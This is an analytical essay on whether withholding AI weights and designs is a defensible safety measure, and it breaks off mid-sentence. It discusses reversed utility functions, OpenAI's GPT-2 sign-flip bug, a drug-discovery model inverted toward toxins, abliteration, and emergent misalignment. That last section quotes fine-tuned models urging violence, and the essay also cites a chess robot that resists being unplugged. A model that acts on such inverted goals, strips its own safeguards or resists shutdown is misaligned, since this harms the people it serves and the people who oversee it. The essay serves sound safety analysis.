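# Is Withholding AI Designs or Restricting Their Copying a Defensible Safety Measure?

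## What can be withheld, and the argument for withholding it

An AI design is everything a person would need to reproduce an AI system: its architecture, code, training method and data, and the numbers that training produces. Withholding is a developer's choice not to publish some part of a design, or to give it only to chosen parties. Governments can force the same result by limiting who may export, publish or copy designs. AI research inherited a habit of publishing from academia and open-source software, so withholding needs a reason, and developers have more than one. In 2026 Meta let anyone download a model called Muse Spark Open but kept its more advanced Muse Wonder to itself. According to TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, the company's Alexandr Wang attributed that general policy to security and performance.

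Secrecy also protects a company's investment, but that is a commercial benefit, and the safety argument for secrecy has to be judged without it. One version of that argument is that if a small change to a good design can produce a system with very different and harmful goals, then publishing the good design gives others most of what they need to build the harmful one.

### The parts of a design

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that programmers build a modern model as a neural network and train it, rather than writing its behaviour by hand. The network consists of layers of simple processing units, and each connection between units has a number, called a weight, for its strength. In training, the network processes examples, and whenever its output is wrong an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the error smaller. The first stage, pre-training,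 uses billions or trillions of examples and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.

Developers then fine-tune the result, which means training it further on a comparatively small set of examples, to make it good at some job or refuse harmful requests. Finally, they put other software around the model, often including filters that block dangerous questions and answers. The refusal training and the filters together make up the model's safeguards. But anyone who has the weights can also fine-tune the model on their own examples, including for harmful purposes.

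What a recipient gains depends on which parts they get. The table condenses the component-by-component guide in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023).

| Part | What it is | What a recipient can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Code that fixes the model's structure | Alone, learn how to train similar models; with the weights, run or fine-tune this one |
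| Trained weights | The final numbers after training | Alone, nothing; with the architecture, run or fine-tune the model very cheaply |
| Weight snapshots | Records of the weights partway through training | With the architecture, run or fine-tune a half-trained model |
| Training code | Code that defines the architecture and adjusts the weights | Rebuild the model from scratch, given data and computing power |
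| Optimised hyperparameters | The settings that worked best, such as the number of layers | Skip an expensive search and train a better model for the same money |
| Training data | The examples | With the architecture and training code, train the model; alone, study what went into it |
| Inference code | Code that runs the finished model | Use the model and build it into products |
| Safety code | Filters within the inference code | See how the developer tried to prevent misuse |
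| Tacit knowledge | Know-how that only certain staff have | Train advanced models more efficiently |

Which components are withheld together matters more than whether any one of them is withheld. Withholding inference code protects very little, since other programmers (or a chatbot) can easily write a replacement. If a developer publishes the training code but keeps the weights, the recipient must still pay for the training run. Seger and colleagues estimated in 2023 that only large technology companies, states and well-funded start-ups could do so for the most capable models. A leading model now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, yet the weights that this money produces usually fit in a file of under 256 gigabytes, as Seger and colleagues noted. Most disputes about withholding are therefore about the weights.

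Disputes over withholding a model need not be all-or-nothing. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) sorts a model's components into datasets, code and weights, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, has pointed out that a developer can release weights, code, data and documentation under different restrictions. For example, vetted researchers might get the weights while the public does not.

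### Open-weight and closed models

Anyone may download, run and change the weights of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and other people can use the model only through the developer's service. Anthropic's Claude is closed, while Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is open-weight (CBS News, *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*).

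Bengio and colleagues describe several levels of access short of releasing a model's weights, from most to least restrictive: no outside use at all, use in an app, use from a customer's own programs, and services that let customers fine-tune the model without holding its weights. A developer who offers fine-tuning as a service can still read the examples that a customer submits, but can't do so once the customer is running the weights on their own machine.

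"Open source" is a stronger term than "open-weight", although people often use it loosely. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) reserves "fully open source" for systems that come with their training data, architecture, training code, weights and documentation, everything needed to reproduce them independently. The additional materials make a large difference to someone studying how a model came to be as it is, but the weights and architecture are enough for someone who wants to misuse it. A restrictive licence will not stop that person, so Seger and colleagues left licences out of their risk analysis.

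Releasing weights is also irreversible. A developer who withholds them can publish them later, but nobody can recall every copy once they are out. If the model turns out to have a flaw, the developer can't make people install a repaired version, and users who find the flaw useful may prefer to keep the old one. This is a reason to wait when a model's dangers are uncertain, though it doesn't settle how long to wait.

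A closed model can still be replicated, which means making another working system from a design. A competitor can steal the weights, rebuild the system independently, or imitate its outputs. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher", and Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Because distillation needs a teacher, it cannot by itself surpass the best existing model, but it can spread that model's abilities to people who never saw its weights.

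### Omohundro's argument

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made an early and unusually plain case for worrying about published designs in a journal article, *Autonomous technology and the greater human good* (2014), excerpts of which he had posted on his website in February 2013. He used the economist's theory of rational choice to analyse autonomous systems in general, not language models, which hardly figured in such discussions then.

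In that theory an agent has a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, and acts to make the expected score as high as possible. Omohundro (2013), in *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward*, and the posts that accompanied it, wrote this out for a system that receives an input and takes an action at each of a fixed number of time steps. *U* scores a whole sequence of inputs, and *P* is the probability of that sequence given the system's actions. Let *h* stand for the inputs so far and *f* for one possible run of inputs from then to the end. In this shorthand the rational action *a* at time *t*, assuming rational actions afterwards, is

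$$a_t^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{f} U(h,f)\, P(h,f \mid a)$$

Under this formula, the system lists every future that might follow each available action, multiplies each future's score by its probability, and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the largest total. The utility function (*U*) supplies the scores, while the system's competence lies in its predictions (*P*) and its search over actions. Replacing *U* therefore directs the same competence towards a different end. In his lecture slides *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, Omohundro (2014) called intelligence and goals "orthogonal", meaning that any level of ability can go with any goal.

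Hence the central claim of Omohundro (2013), in *Some simple systems would be very harmful*: once designs for powerful autonomous systems are widely available, turning one into a harmful system "would just involve simple modifications to the utility function". He sorted harmful systems into seven categories, from bad to worse on what he called one ethical scale:

- Sloppy: the designers meant the system to be safe but designed it incorrectly.
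- Simplistic: nobody meant harm, but the system has harmful unintended consequences.
- Greedy: the utility function rewards control of as much matter and free energy (energy available to do work) as possible.
- Destructive: it rewards using up free energy as fast as possible.
- Murderous: it rewards the destruction of other systems.
- Sadistic: it rewards thwarting other systems' goals.
- Sadoprolific: it rewards creating as many other systems as possible and then thwarting their goals.

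The 2014 slides omit the sadoprolific system and keep the other six.

Omohundro's example of an innocent goal gone wrong is a chess robot that maximises the number of games it wins against good players. The robot can't win any more games once it is unplugged, so its highest-scoring action may be to stop people from reaching the plug. Money and computing power would also help it win, and a utility function about chess includes no penalty for stealing them. Omohundro concluded that most simple utility functions lead to harm. His argument complicates the case for withholding, because sloppy and simplistic systems come from builders who meant well. Hiding a sound design from those builders does not help them, and they may do worse without one to copy. Withholding is most useful against somebody who would take a capable system and deliberately give it a terrible goal.

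Omohundro also argued that safe systems would need more resources than harmful ones just to keep parity, because guarantees of safety limit what a system may do, while a harmful system without those limits can be more aggressive and use its resources more efficiently. He argued this from general considerations and offered no measurement. Safe systems could instead have the advantage where a system depends on human cooperation, since people will sell computing power and services more readily to a system they trust. Omohundro thought it important to find out what multiple of a harmful system's resources an enforcer would need to stop it. If safe systems do need more resources, a delay in copying is most useful when the people who have them use the time to get further ahead.

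Omohundro concluded that the world needs ways to stop harmful systems, whether by preventing their creation, detecting and stopping them early in deployment, or stopping them after they have gained significant resources. He compared them to forest fires, which are easy to put out early and very hard to contain later. Withholding a design is one of several means of prevention. The one he developed at most length was a sequence of provably safe systems, each helping to build a more powerful successor. He also wanted infrastructure that would detect dangerous systems, preferably before deployment, and conceded that this pointed towards pervasive surveillance and a loss of freedom. He hoped that monitoring could identify precisely specified dangerous behaviour and provably keep everything else private.

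Ten years later, Omohundro returned to the subject with the physicist Max Tegmark, this time explicitly considering open-source AI. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposed hardware that runs only programs carrying a mathematical proof that they obey set safety rules. A malicious user with a complete design would then still have no powerful machine that would run the harmful version. Tegmark and Omohundro also wanted to prevent the theft of powerful AI systems, so they saw some value in restricting access. But their scheme relies mainly on limiting what the hardware will run, which requires a global industry standard, and that is much harder to arrange than keeping a file private.

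### Three harmful results

Someone who obtains a good design and alters it could produce several quite different things, and arguments about open models often fail to distinguish them.

The alteration might give the system a different goal, as in Omohundro's case of a murderous system. Such a system is dangerous no matter who uses it, and even if nobody does, because the harm comes from the goal it pursues.

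The alteration might instead produce a system that obeys anyone. Such a system has stopped refusing requests, and any harm begins with the person giving instructions rather than with hostile goals of its own. Seger and colleagues report that deleting a single line of inference code removes the safety filter from Stable Diffusion, an image generator. "Abliteration" alters a model to remove refusals that come from training, and CBS News found more than 8,000 models listed under the word "abliterated" on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

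The remaining possibility is a system that can do something dangerous that the original could not. Seger and colleagues judged creating such a system harder than removing filters, because it takes a suitable dataset, computing power and the expertise to use them. If a model contains no useful information about pathogens, removing its refusals does not add any.

Evidence for one of these results is weak evidence for the others. The thousands of abliterated models show that people can and do remove refusals, but not that a small change gives a model murderous aims. The results also call for different remedies. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) separates misuse, where a person puts a system to harmful ends, from misalignment, where the system's own aims are at fault. It relies on keeping dangerous capabilities away from the wrong people to prevent misuse, and begins with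 better training and oversight to address misalignment. Omohundro's scenario involves both problems, because a malicious person deliberately builds the misaligned system. Withholding can hinder that person, but it doesn't address a goal that went wrong inside the developer's own laboratory.

### The chain of premises

A defender of withholding needs several steps to get from the claim that a small change would make a design harmful to the conclusion that its developer should withhold it.

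1. Small changes suffice. Turning the good design into a harmful system must take much less effort than building the harmful system from nothing. In Omohundro's formula it does, since *U* has a place of its own. A language model has no such place, only weights, so for current systems the question falls to experiments on retrained models.
2. Others would make them. Somebody with access must want the harmful version, or blunder into it, and have the skill to produce it. Bengio and colleagues expect many users of open-weight models to lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, and worry about the highly motivated few.
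3. Withholding delays them. If thieves or rivals would have an equivalent system within weeks, withholding gains only those weeks. If an equally capable design is already public, it gains almost nothing. Here the useful quantity is marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do without it.
4. The delay is worth its cost. Outsiders who cannot get the weights cannot freely inspect the model, adapt it to a neglected language or run it on private data, and in a July 2026 letter more than 70 companies urged policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models.
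5. Nothing milder would do. A developer could publish some parts and keep others, release in stages, or offer vetted access, in which only approved users get the model, under conditions the developer can enforce. Full withholding needs a reason why these would fail.

The argument needs all five premises to be true. Someone who gives each an 80 per cent chance, and treats them as independent, should give all five together about a 33 per cent chance. The premises are not really independent, and the cost and length of a delay are matters of degree, so the figure is only a warning against accepting the conclusion because each step seems plausible. Whether the premises hold will also depend on the harmful result in question. Small changes might easily be enough to make a model obey anyone, but fall well short of giving it a new capability. Each premise therefore needs testing in turn, beginning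 with the distance between a good utility function and a harmful one.

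## How close a harmful goal can lie to a good one

The premise that a small change can make a good design harmful is easiest to check when designers write the system's goal as a utility function, where the smallest interesting change is adding a minus sign.

### Reversing a utility function

Suppose a medical agent must give a patient one of three drugs. It estimates how likely each outcome is with each drug, and its utility function, *U*, scores the outcomes. The numbers in this example are invented.

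| Outcome | *U* | −*U* | Chance with drug A | Chance with drug B | Chance with drug C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient recovers | 10 | −10 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Patient dies | −10 | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Patient lives on in permanent agony | −100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

To rate a drug, the agent multiplies each outcome's score by its chance and adds up the results. With *U*, drug A comes to 8, drug B to −10 and drug C to −91, so the agent gives drug A. Now replace *U* with −*U* and leave everything else alone. The totals become −8, 10 and 91, and the agent gives drug C, the worst of the three for the patient. The same thing happens with any number of actions and outcomes, because reversing every score reverses every total:

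$$\arg\max_a \mathbb{E}[-U \mid a] = \arg\min_a \mathbb{E}[U \mid a]$$

The reversed agent is as competent as the original because it uses the same estimates. With the same medical knowledge, it can pick the worst drug as reliably as the original picked the best. Improving the estimates would therefore make it more harmful, just as it would make the original more helpful. Omohundro was right that a simple modification is enough to make an agent built this way harmful, even at the sadistic end of his scale.

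However, the reversed agent preferred agony to death only because *U* had given agony a lower score than death. If *U* had given both the same score, −*U* would have too. The harm that a reversal can do therefore depends on how much the original goal specifies about bad outcomes, which designers can partly control.

### Yudkowsky's separation principle

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, turned this into a design principle in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, an article on Arbital, a website that explained technical ideas. He argued that the design of an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with abilities as broad as a person's, should be far from any design that would produce a fate worse than death. He called the risk of such a fate hyperexistential, and included any outcome worse than an AGI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with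 paperclips, the field's stock example of a worthless goal.

A harmful goal is close to a good one, roughly, when little has to go wrong for an AGI to end up with the harmful goal instead. Suppose that developers managed to write down human values exactly, as a function *V*, and built an AGI to maximise it. Yudkowsky argued that, unless they are certain that they have aimed the AGI at *V* correctly, they have also built something very near an AGI that maximises −*V*. An exact *V* would also show an extortionist that the most effective threat against the AGI is the worst possible outcome, which gives anyone who wants to coerce the AGI a reason to prepare that outcome.

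On the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik describes a related worry that he calls a "near miss". Developers might get an AGI's values almost right, and some of the resulting systems could cause astronomical amounts of suffering. An AGI that is indifferent to people might kill them, but it has no particular reason to keep them alive in misery. If Tomasik and Yudkowsky are right, getting closer to a good goal does not make a system steadily safer. Oddly, this would mean that the more accurately a written goal captures human values, the stronger the reason to keep it private.

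### Moving the worst outcomes further away

Yudkowsky considered and rejected an obvious patch, which is to give the AGI the utility function *U* = *V* + *W*, where *W* assigns an enormous negative score to something harmless, such as a piece of paper bearing a particular string of characters. Normally the AGI avoids making the paper. If a cosmic ray flips the sign of *U*, the AGI covers the universe with such papers instead, which is a catastrophe, but no worse than covering it with paperclips. An extortionist would also threaten to produce the paper. In the medical example, the decoy adds a fourth option that scores −1,000. The reversed agent scores it 1,000 and drug C 91, so it prefers the decoy.

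However, Yudkowsky thought the AGI would remove the decoy. A capable AGI may design its own successor, and it will judge the successor's utility function by its current one. Nobody has any reason to write that string on paper except that *W* singles it out. Once the AGI works this out, it can best prevent the paper by leaving *W* out of the successor. In Yudkowsky's terms, *U* is not reflectively consistent, meaning that an agent with *U* would choose to change it.

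He then suggested a revised patch, in which *W* would penalise some event that people don't care about but that would happen at least once anyway. Deleting *W* would not prevent the event, so the AGI would have less reason to delete it. The designers would need to weight *W* so that the AGI put only a little effort into preventing the event and did not neglect *V*. Neither version of the decoy helps if the fault reverses the sign of *V* alone, because an AGI that maximises −*V* + *W* avoids the decoy and pursues the worst outcome according to *V*.

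Yudkowsky's deeper solution was to build an AGI that contains no description of the worst outcomes. An early AGI would carry out limited tasks and avoid all side effects except those its operators had approved, so it could avoid terrible side effects without having them described to it. If people labelled training examples for it, they would give death and everything worse than death the same label, "bad". In the medical example, death and agony would both score −10, so the reversed agent would rate drugs B and C equally, at 10 each. It would still harm the patient, and might give drug C by chance, but it would no longer seek out agony. Yudkowsky was counting on fates worse than death being so rare among possible outcomes that a system is unlikely to cause one without aiming to.

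One reader of the Arbital article objected that an AGI that cannot tell death from something worse cannot choose the lesser evil, and would refuse a severely ill person who begged to die. Another could not easily picture a way to learn what people value without also learning what they disvalue. To find out whether somebody values being free of pain, you have to compare that state with being in pain. The article makes a similar point, that anything with enough information to identify all of *V* can also identify the worst outcomes in *V*. Yudkowsky therefore concluded that developers of an early AGI should not try to teach it human values in general. A language model trained on human writing can hardly avoid learning about those values, since people have written at length about what they dread.

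Even complete success would only remove the fates worse than death. Yudkowsky conceded that an AGI powerful enough to save the world is unavoidably close to one that destroys it, because removing its internal limits would be enough. His only answer to ordinary extinction was to prevent the errors that would cause it. He gave the example of a calculator that correctly answers 34 for 17 + 17, which is very close to one that answers −34. This worries nobody, because engineers make sure that the error doesn't occur. That gives a developer some reassurance about faults, but none about a person who has a copy of the AGI and wants it to do harm.

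The researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested making a flipped sign harmless. Let *U* run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best, and let *X* be some trivial feature of the world, such as the position of a switch, that the agent can easily set to 1 or −1. The agent's goal is to maximise the product *XU*:

$$\max XU = 1 \ \text{ at } X=1,\ U=1 \qquad\qquad \min XU = -1 \ \text{ at } X=-1,\ U=1$$

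An agent with the correct sign sets the switch to 1 and pursues the best outcome. One with the wrong sign minimises the product, so it sets the switch to −1 and also pursues the best outcome.

The scale must not go below zero, because with the current medical scores even a correctly built agent would set *X* to −1, give drug C and score 91. Rescaling the scores to 1 for recovery, about 0.82 for death and 0 for agony prevents this, but a sign error in the original scores, before the rescaling, would recreate the danger.

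The decoy and the switch protect only against accidents, since anyone who has the design and wants a harmful system can delete them. Leaving out the worst outcomes hinders that person more, because they would have to put back what the designers omitted.

### The sign error at OpenAI

Programmers do make sign errors, and one such error produced a small working example of a reversed goal. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) describes an OpenAI project to train GPT-2, an early language model, on human judgments. In one task, hired labellers read a short passage from a book with four possible continuations and chose the most "positive and happy" one. The team used about 5,000 of these choices to train a separate network, the reward model, to score any continuation. They then trained GPT-2 by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to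 write continuations that scored higher. The reward model is about as close as a language model's training comes to an explicit utility function.

A model that pursues the score alone soon stops writing English. Without a constraint, GPT-2 produced strings like "easily easily easily!". The team therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model's language:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

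Here *x* is the passage, *y* the continuation and *r* the reward model's score. The original model gives the continuation probability *ρ*, and the model in training gives it probability *π*. If *π* is much higher than *ρ*, the logarithm is large and the total reward *R* falls. Researchers call this a KL penalty, after the standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and *β* sets its strength.

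While reorganising the code, the team introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues note that this would usually produce incoherent text, and the formula shows why: reversing all of *R* also turns the penalty into a bonus for abandoning ordinary language. But the same bug flipped the sign of the penalty as well. The two reversals of the penalty would cancel out, leaving the model to maximise

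$$-r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

With the signs correct, the ideal model gives each continuation a probability proportional to *ρ* times *e* to the power *r*/*β*. This is the original model, adjusted to favour text that scores well. The bug changes the exponent to −*r*/*β*, so the ideal model still writes the original model's fluent English but favours the text the labellers would have liked least.

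The labellers' instructions told them to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if its attitude was positive. GPT-2, which was being rewarded for writing what they would like least, quickly learned to write only sexually explicit text, however innocent the passage it started from. Ziegler and colleagues called the result "not gibberish but maximally bad output". It was maximally bad only on the labellers' scale, since GPT-2 could do nothing but write about two dozen tokens (words or parts of words) at a time.

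Nobody noticed the problem until the training had finished, because the researchers were asleep. *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of the work, says that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets factory workers halt the production line, could have prevented the problem by letting any labeller who saw the output going wrong stop the training.

The episode supports the Arbital reader's doubt that anyone could teach a system values without also teaching it disvalues. The labellers only picked the best of four continuations, but each choice also marked the other three as worse. A reward model trained on enough of those choices could be used to train GPT-2 to produce the lowest-scoring text as well as the highest-scoring.

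### A deliberate reversal in drug discovery

A few years after the OpenAI team reversed their goal by mistake, researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that looks for drugs for rare and infectious diseases, did something similar on purpose. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, the company had been invited to a conference on chemical and biological weapons to speak about how software like its own could be misused. Its chief executive, Sean Ekins, and a senior scientist, Fabio Urbina, wondered what would happen if their molecule-designing software looked for toxicity instead of avoiding it.

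They ran the software overnight. In less than six hours on a 2015 Mac, it generated 40,000 candidate substances, including known chemical weapons and many unfamiliar molecules that it predicted would be highly toxic. Urbina found the output eerily similar to the company's ordinary work. He and Ekins were uncomfortable enough to stop there, without narrowing the list or testing anything, and they published their account as a warning in 2022.

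The 2026 review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* describes generative design methods as "indifferent to the sign of the objective they optimise", a property the medical agent also had. According to the review, the exercise showed that people could easily redirect the software and that the redirected search was productive, but not that the molecules were as toxic as predicted, since nobody made any of them.

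Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence researcher at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly failed to achieve in practice what was possible in theory. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought that generating candidates so quickly could still speed up weapons development.

The exercise is better evidence about misuse than about autonomous systems that aim to kill, because the software only proposed molecules and a person would have had to carry out any harm. But it is a real example of a useful system that stayed competent when its goal was reversed, in a field where the results could be much more dangerous than GPT-2's obscene stories.

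### What counts as a small change

People might call the change in either case small, but they could mean several things by it.

| Measure of size | Example | What it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the edit | One bug flipped two signs at OpenAI | Chance of an accident |
| Parameters altered | The training that followed acted on a model with 774 million parameters | How different the finished model is |
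| Cost | The drug-discovery run took under six hours on an old computer | Ease of deliberate misuse |
| Skill | Users of such software still need to understand chemistry or toxicology | Ease of deliberate misuse |

The length of an edit matters for accidents because a typing error or a memory fault can flip a sign but is very unlikely to produce a page of working code. It matters much less when someone intends harm, because that person can write a thousand new lines or have a chatbot write them.

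A harmful goal can seem close to a good one when judged by the length of the edit, but far from it when judged by the number of parameters altered. The mistake in OpenAI's code was tiny, but it produced a harmful model only after reinforcement learning had run, normally for two million practice episodes. Almost all of that model's parameters might have differed from those of a correctly trained one. The number of altered parameters is a poor guide to effort, since the computer makes all those adjustments without further human work.

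The effort and skill required are more relevant to the argument for withholding, because its first premise compares the effort of altering a design with that of building a harmful system from nothing. The work took only six hours on an old computer because the company had already built its software. Tech Brew's *Drug-discovery AI can be inverted to create chemical weapons, scientists find* reports the researchers' view that such systems "dramatically lower technical thresholds", although users still need expertise in chemistry or toxicology. The alteration was therefore easy, but keeping this particular model secret would have achieved little because, as Tech Brew also notes, it resembled readily available open-source software.

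Published materials can similarly reduce the work needed to train a harmful language model. Ziegler and colleagues released their training code, fine-tuned versions of a smaller model and some of the labellers' choices. An outsider who wanted to repeat the bug deliberately would still have had to pay for a training run, but could have skipped much of the programming and some of the labelling, since data on what people like best can also be used to identify what they like least. By this measure, preference data and reward models deserve more attention in release decisions than they would get if developers considered only the finished model's weights.

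### Why nearness does not make a change likely

A harmful design can be one character away from a good one and still be very hard to reach by accident. A program of a million characters has many millions of possible one-character changes. Most have no important effect or stop the program from working properly, and very few reverse its goal while leaving the rest of the program working. How close the two designs are also depends on how the designers write the system. They could put a harmful goal one character away from almost any program by adding a switch that selects it.

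Most sign errors would simply break a system. OpenAI's bug left the text coherent only because there was an additional reversal. Many learning systems receive a bonus for trying new strategies, and if a sign error turned that bonus into a penalty, the system would probably never learn much. A sign error could lead to a fate worse than death only if the system were highly capable, its description of human values were accurate, and the error reversed that description without damaging anything else.

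A reversed goal is more dangerous if the error occurs when the system is already capable. A system trained with a reversed goal from the start will probably misbehave conspicuously while it is still weak, and its developers can switch it off. Suppose instead that a deployed system keeps learning from a database, and a programmer reverses the meaning of a yes-or-no field without updating the software that reads it. The system would then start to work against its purpose with all its abilities intact. Developers have tests and monitoring for such faults, and a complete reversal should be easier to spot than a subtle error. But these protections sometimes fail, and because computing time is expensive, training continues through the night, when a fault may go unnoticed for longer.

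These objections imply that any one accident is improbable, but publication increases the number of people who can have one. If 100 groups each ran a copy of a design, and each had an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophic reversal, the chance of at least one would be nearly 10 per cent. These figures are illustrative. The actual risk could be higher, because some groups would probably be less careful than the original developer, or lower, because groups might learn from one another's mistakes.

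The objections are much weaker when the concern is deliberate misuse. Someone who wants the harmful version looks for the alteration that works rather than making changes at random, and loses only time and computing power when an attempt fails. The people in the 2022 exercise acted deliberately and knew which part of their software to change.

They could find that part because the goal was separate from the rest of the system, as *U* is in Omohundro's formula and as the reward model was in OpenAI's training code. A finished language model has no separate part for its goal, because the reward model is not among its weights. People usually have to train the model further to change its behaviour, and this can have effects well beyond the training examples, including the broad harmful behaviour that researchers call emergent misalignment.

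## What a little retraining does to a finished model

For language models, the premise that small changes suffice depends on how much retraining it takes to make a well-behaved model harmful, and on what kind of harmful model results. The best-known evidence comes from researchers who tried to teach a model one narrow bad habit and found that it behaved badly in much broader ways.

### The insecure-code experiment

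In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 short programming tasks. In each example, a user asked for ordinary help and the reply was only code, with a security hole and no comment or warning. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reprints a typical example. The user wants a script that fetches alerts from a web address. The code in the reply checks that the address belongs to the user's company, but the pattern it uses is so loose that an attacker's address could also pass.

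The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on new tasks, as intended. It also began to give alarming answers to questions unrelated to programming. Asked for philosophical thoughts about AI, it sometimes replied that AIs should enslave humans. It suggested hiring a hitman to a user who had had enough of her husband, and taking expired medicines to a user who was bored. Betley and colleagues put eight such questions to the model repeatedly and had GPT-4o grade the answers for harm and coherence. They counted 20 per cent of the fine-tuned model's answers as misaligned, and none of the original model's.

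However, they had picked those eight questions because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions they had fixed in advance, the rate was only 6 per cent, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. Schreiber and Goldstein also repeated the GPT-4o experiment and got 7.5 per cent on the eight selected questions, against 0.2 per cent for a copy trained on secure code. The effect is real, but 6 per cent is a better guess than 20 per cent at how often such a model goes wrong, and neither set of questions looks much like ordinary use.

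Betley and colleagues then ran a control that kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user openly asks for it, for instance to teach a security course. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduces a request of this kind, in which the user is testing a security scanner and a note explains that the vulnerabilities are intentional. GPT-4o did not become broadly misaligned after training on these examples. The code alone therefore can't explain the effect, and Betley and colleagues suspect that the apparent intent behind it does. Slipping a security hole into a trusting user's program suggests malice in a way that supplying one on request doesn't. A developer who screened only the replies in a customer's training data could not tell the harmful dataset from the harmless one.

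Another control shows that emergent misalignment differs from the removal of refusals. Betley and colleagues trained a model to comply with harmful requests, and it did, but it did not start suggesting that unhappy wives hire hitmen. The insecure-code model still mostly refused openly harmful requests, so this method would be of little use to a criminal who wants an obedient assistant. The result is closer to what Omohundro had in mind, a system that behaves badly without anyone asking it to.

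### How often other models go the same way

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the experiment on 12 open models, twice each in nearly all cases. They wrote 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do after a betrayal, and had another AI model grade how each fine-tuned model completed them. In DeepSeek-V3.1's completions of that sentence, the speaker ended the friendship when the model had been trained on secure code, but tracked the person down with a gun when it had been trained on insecure code. They counted a model as emergently misaligned only if its insecure-code version scored significantly worse than its secure-code version, which excludes damage that any fine-tuning would have done.

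| Model | Parameters (billions) | Runs with the effect | Last checkpoint without it, of 40 steps | Share of the coding task learned by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | Both | 8 and 8 | 93% and 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | Both | 24 and 12 | 97% and 75% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | One | 36 | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | One | 28 | 87% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | One | 32 | 100% |
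| Seven others | 4 to 120 | None | | |

Only two of the 12 models showed the effect consistently, and both were very large. Across these models and GPT-4o, the correlation between size and severity was 0.67. Schreiber and Goldstein concede that a couple of the largest models could account for that correlation, and that size is hard to separate from model family in so small a sample. Betley and colleagues had seen a similar pattern among OpenAI's models, with almost no effect in the weaker ones and about 50 per cent misaligned answers from GPT-4.1. If the pattern holds, tests on a smaller version of a frontier model would falsely reassure anyone deciding whether to release it.

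But insecure code is rather weak training data for causing misalignment. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 became misaligned by the same test. This is partly unsurprising, since a model that has learned to endanger patients will do badly on questions about human safety. Still, the 2-in-12 result applies only to the insecure code dataset, and a person with the weights can choose another.

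A separate benchmark deals with the overlap directly. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and help with chemical or biological weapons. They left out test questions from the same field as the training data. For 12 of the datasets they also trained a control on the same prompts with good answers. If *r* is the rate of some bad behaviour before fine-tuning and *r′* the rate afterwards, their score is

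$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

A score of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model now misbehaves in every answer that counts. The controls stayed near 0, so the bad answers in the training data caused the change, not fine-tuning itself or the pointed wording of the test questions.

The models' scores, averaged over all datasets and behaviours, ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with Llama-3.3-70B at 0.306 and Gemma-4-31B at 0.079. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship between score and model size. This doesn't quite contradict Schreiber and Goldstein, whose consistent cases were all above 200 billion parameters, because the largest model in the benchmark has 70 billion. Within the benchmark's size range, though, a developer can't predict a model's susceptibility from its size and would have to test that particular model.

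The results at both ends of the ranking are hard to interpret. Ministral lost almost seven percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may come from reduced ability. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual architecture, and the fine-tuning method left large parts of it unchanged, so a different method might give a different result. Domingues and colleagues also trained each model only once on each dataset, and Schreiber and Goldstein's results show how much a second run can differ.

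The benchmark also shows that a single rate can miss a lot. Models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers on average to Betley's eight questions, yet their discrimination score rose by 0.18. Deception increased in every model. Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons moved least, never above 0.176 for any model. This fits the earlier point that changing a model's inclinations does not give it knowledge it lacks.

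### How small the change is

Schreiber and Goldstein trained each model once through 5,400 coding examples, in batches of 128, which makes 43 adjustments of the weights. The largest model they tested, DeepSeek-V3.1, is a later version of DeepSeek-V3, whose developers pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The coding examples are short. Supposing that each has 500 tokens, counting request and reply, the ratio is

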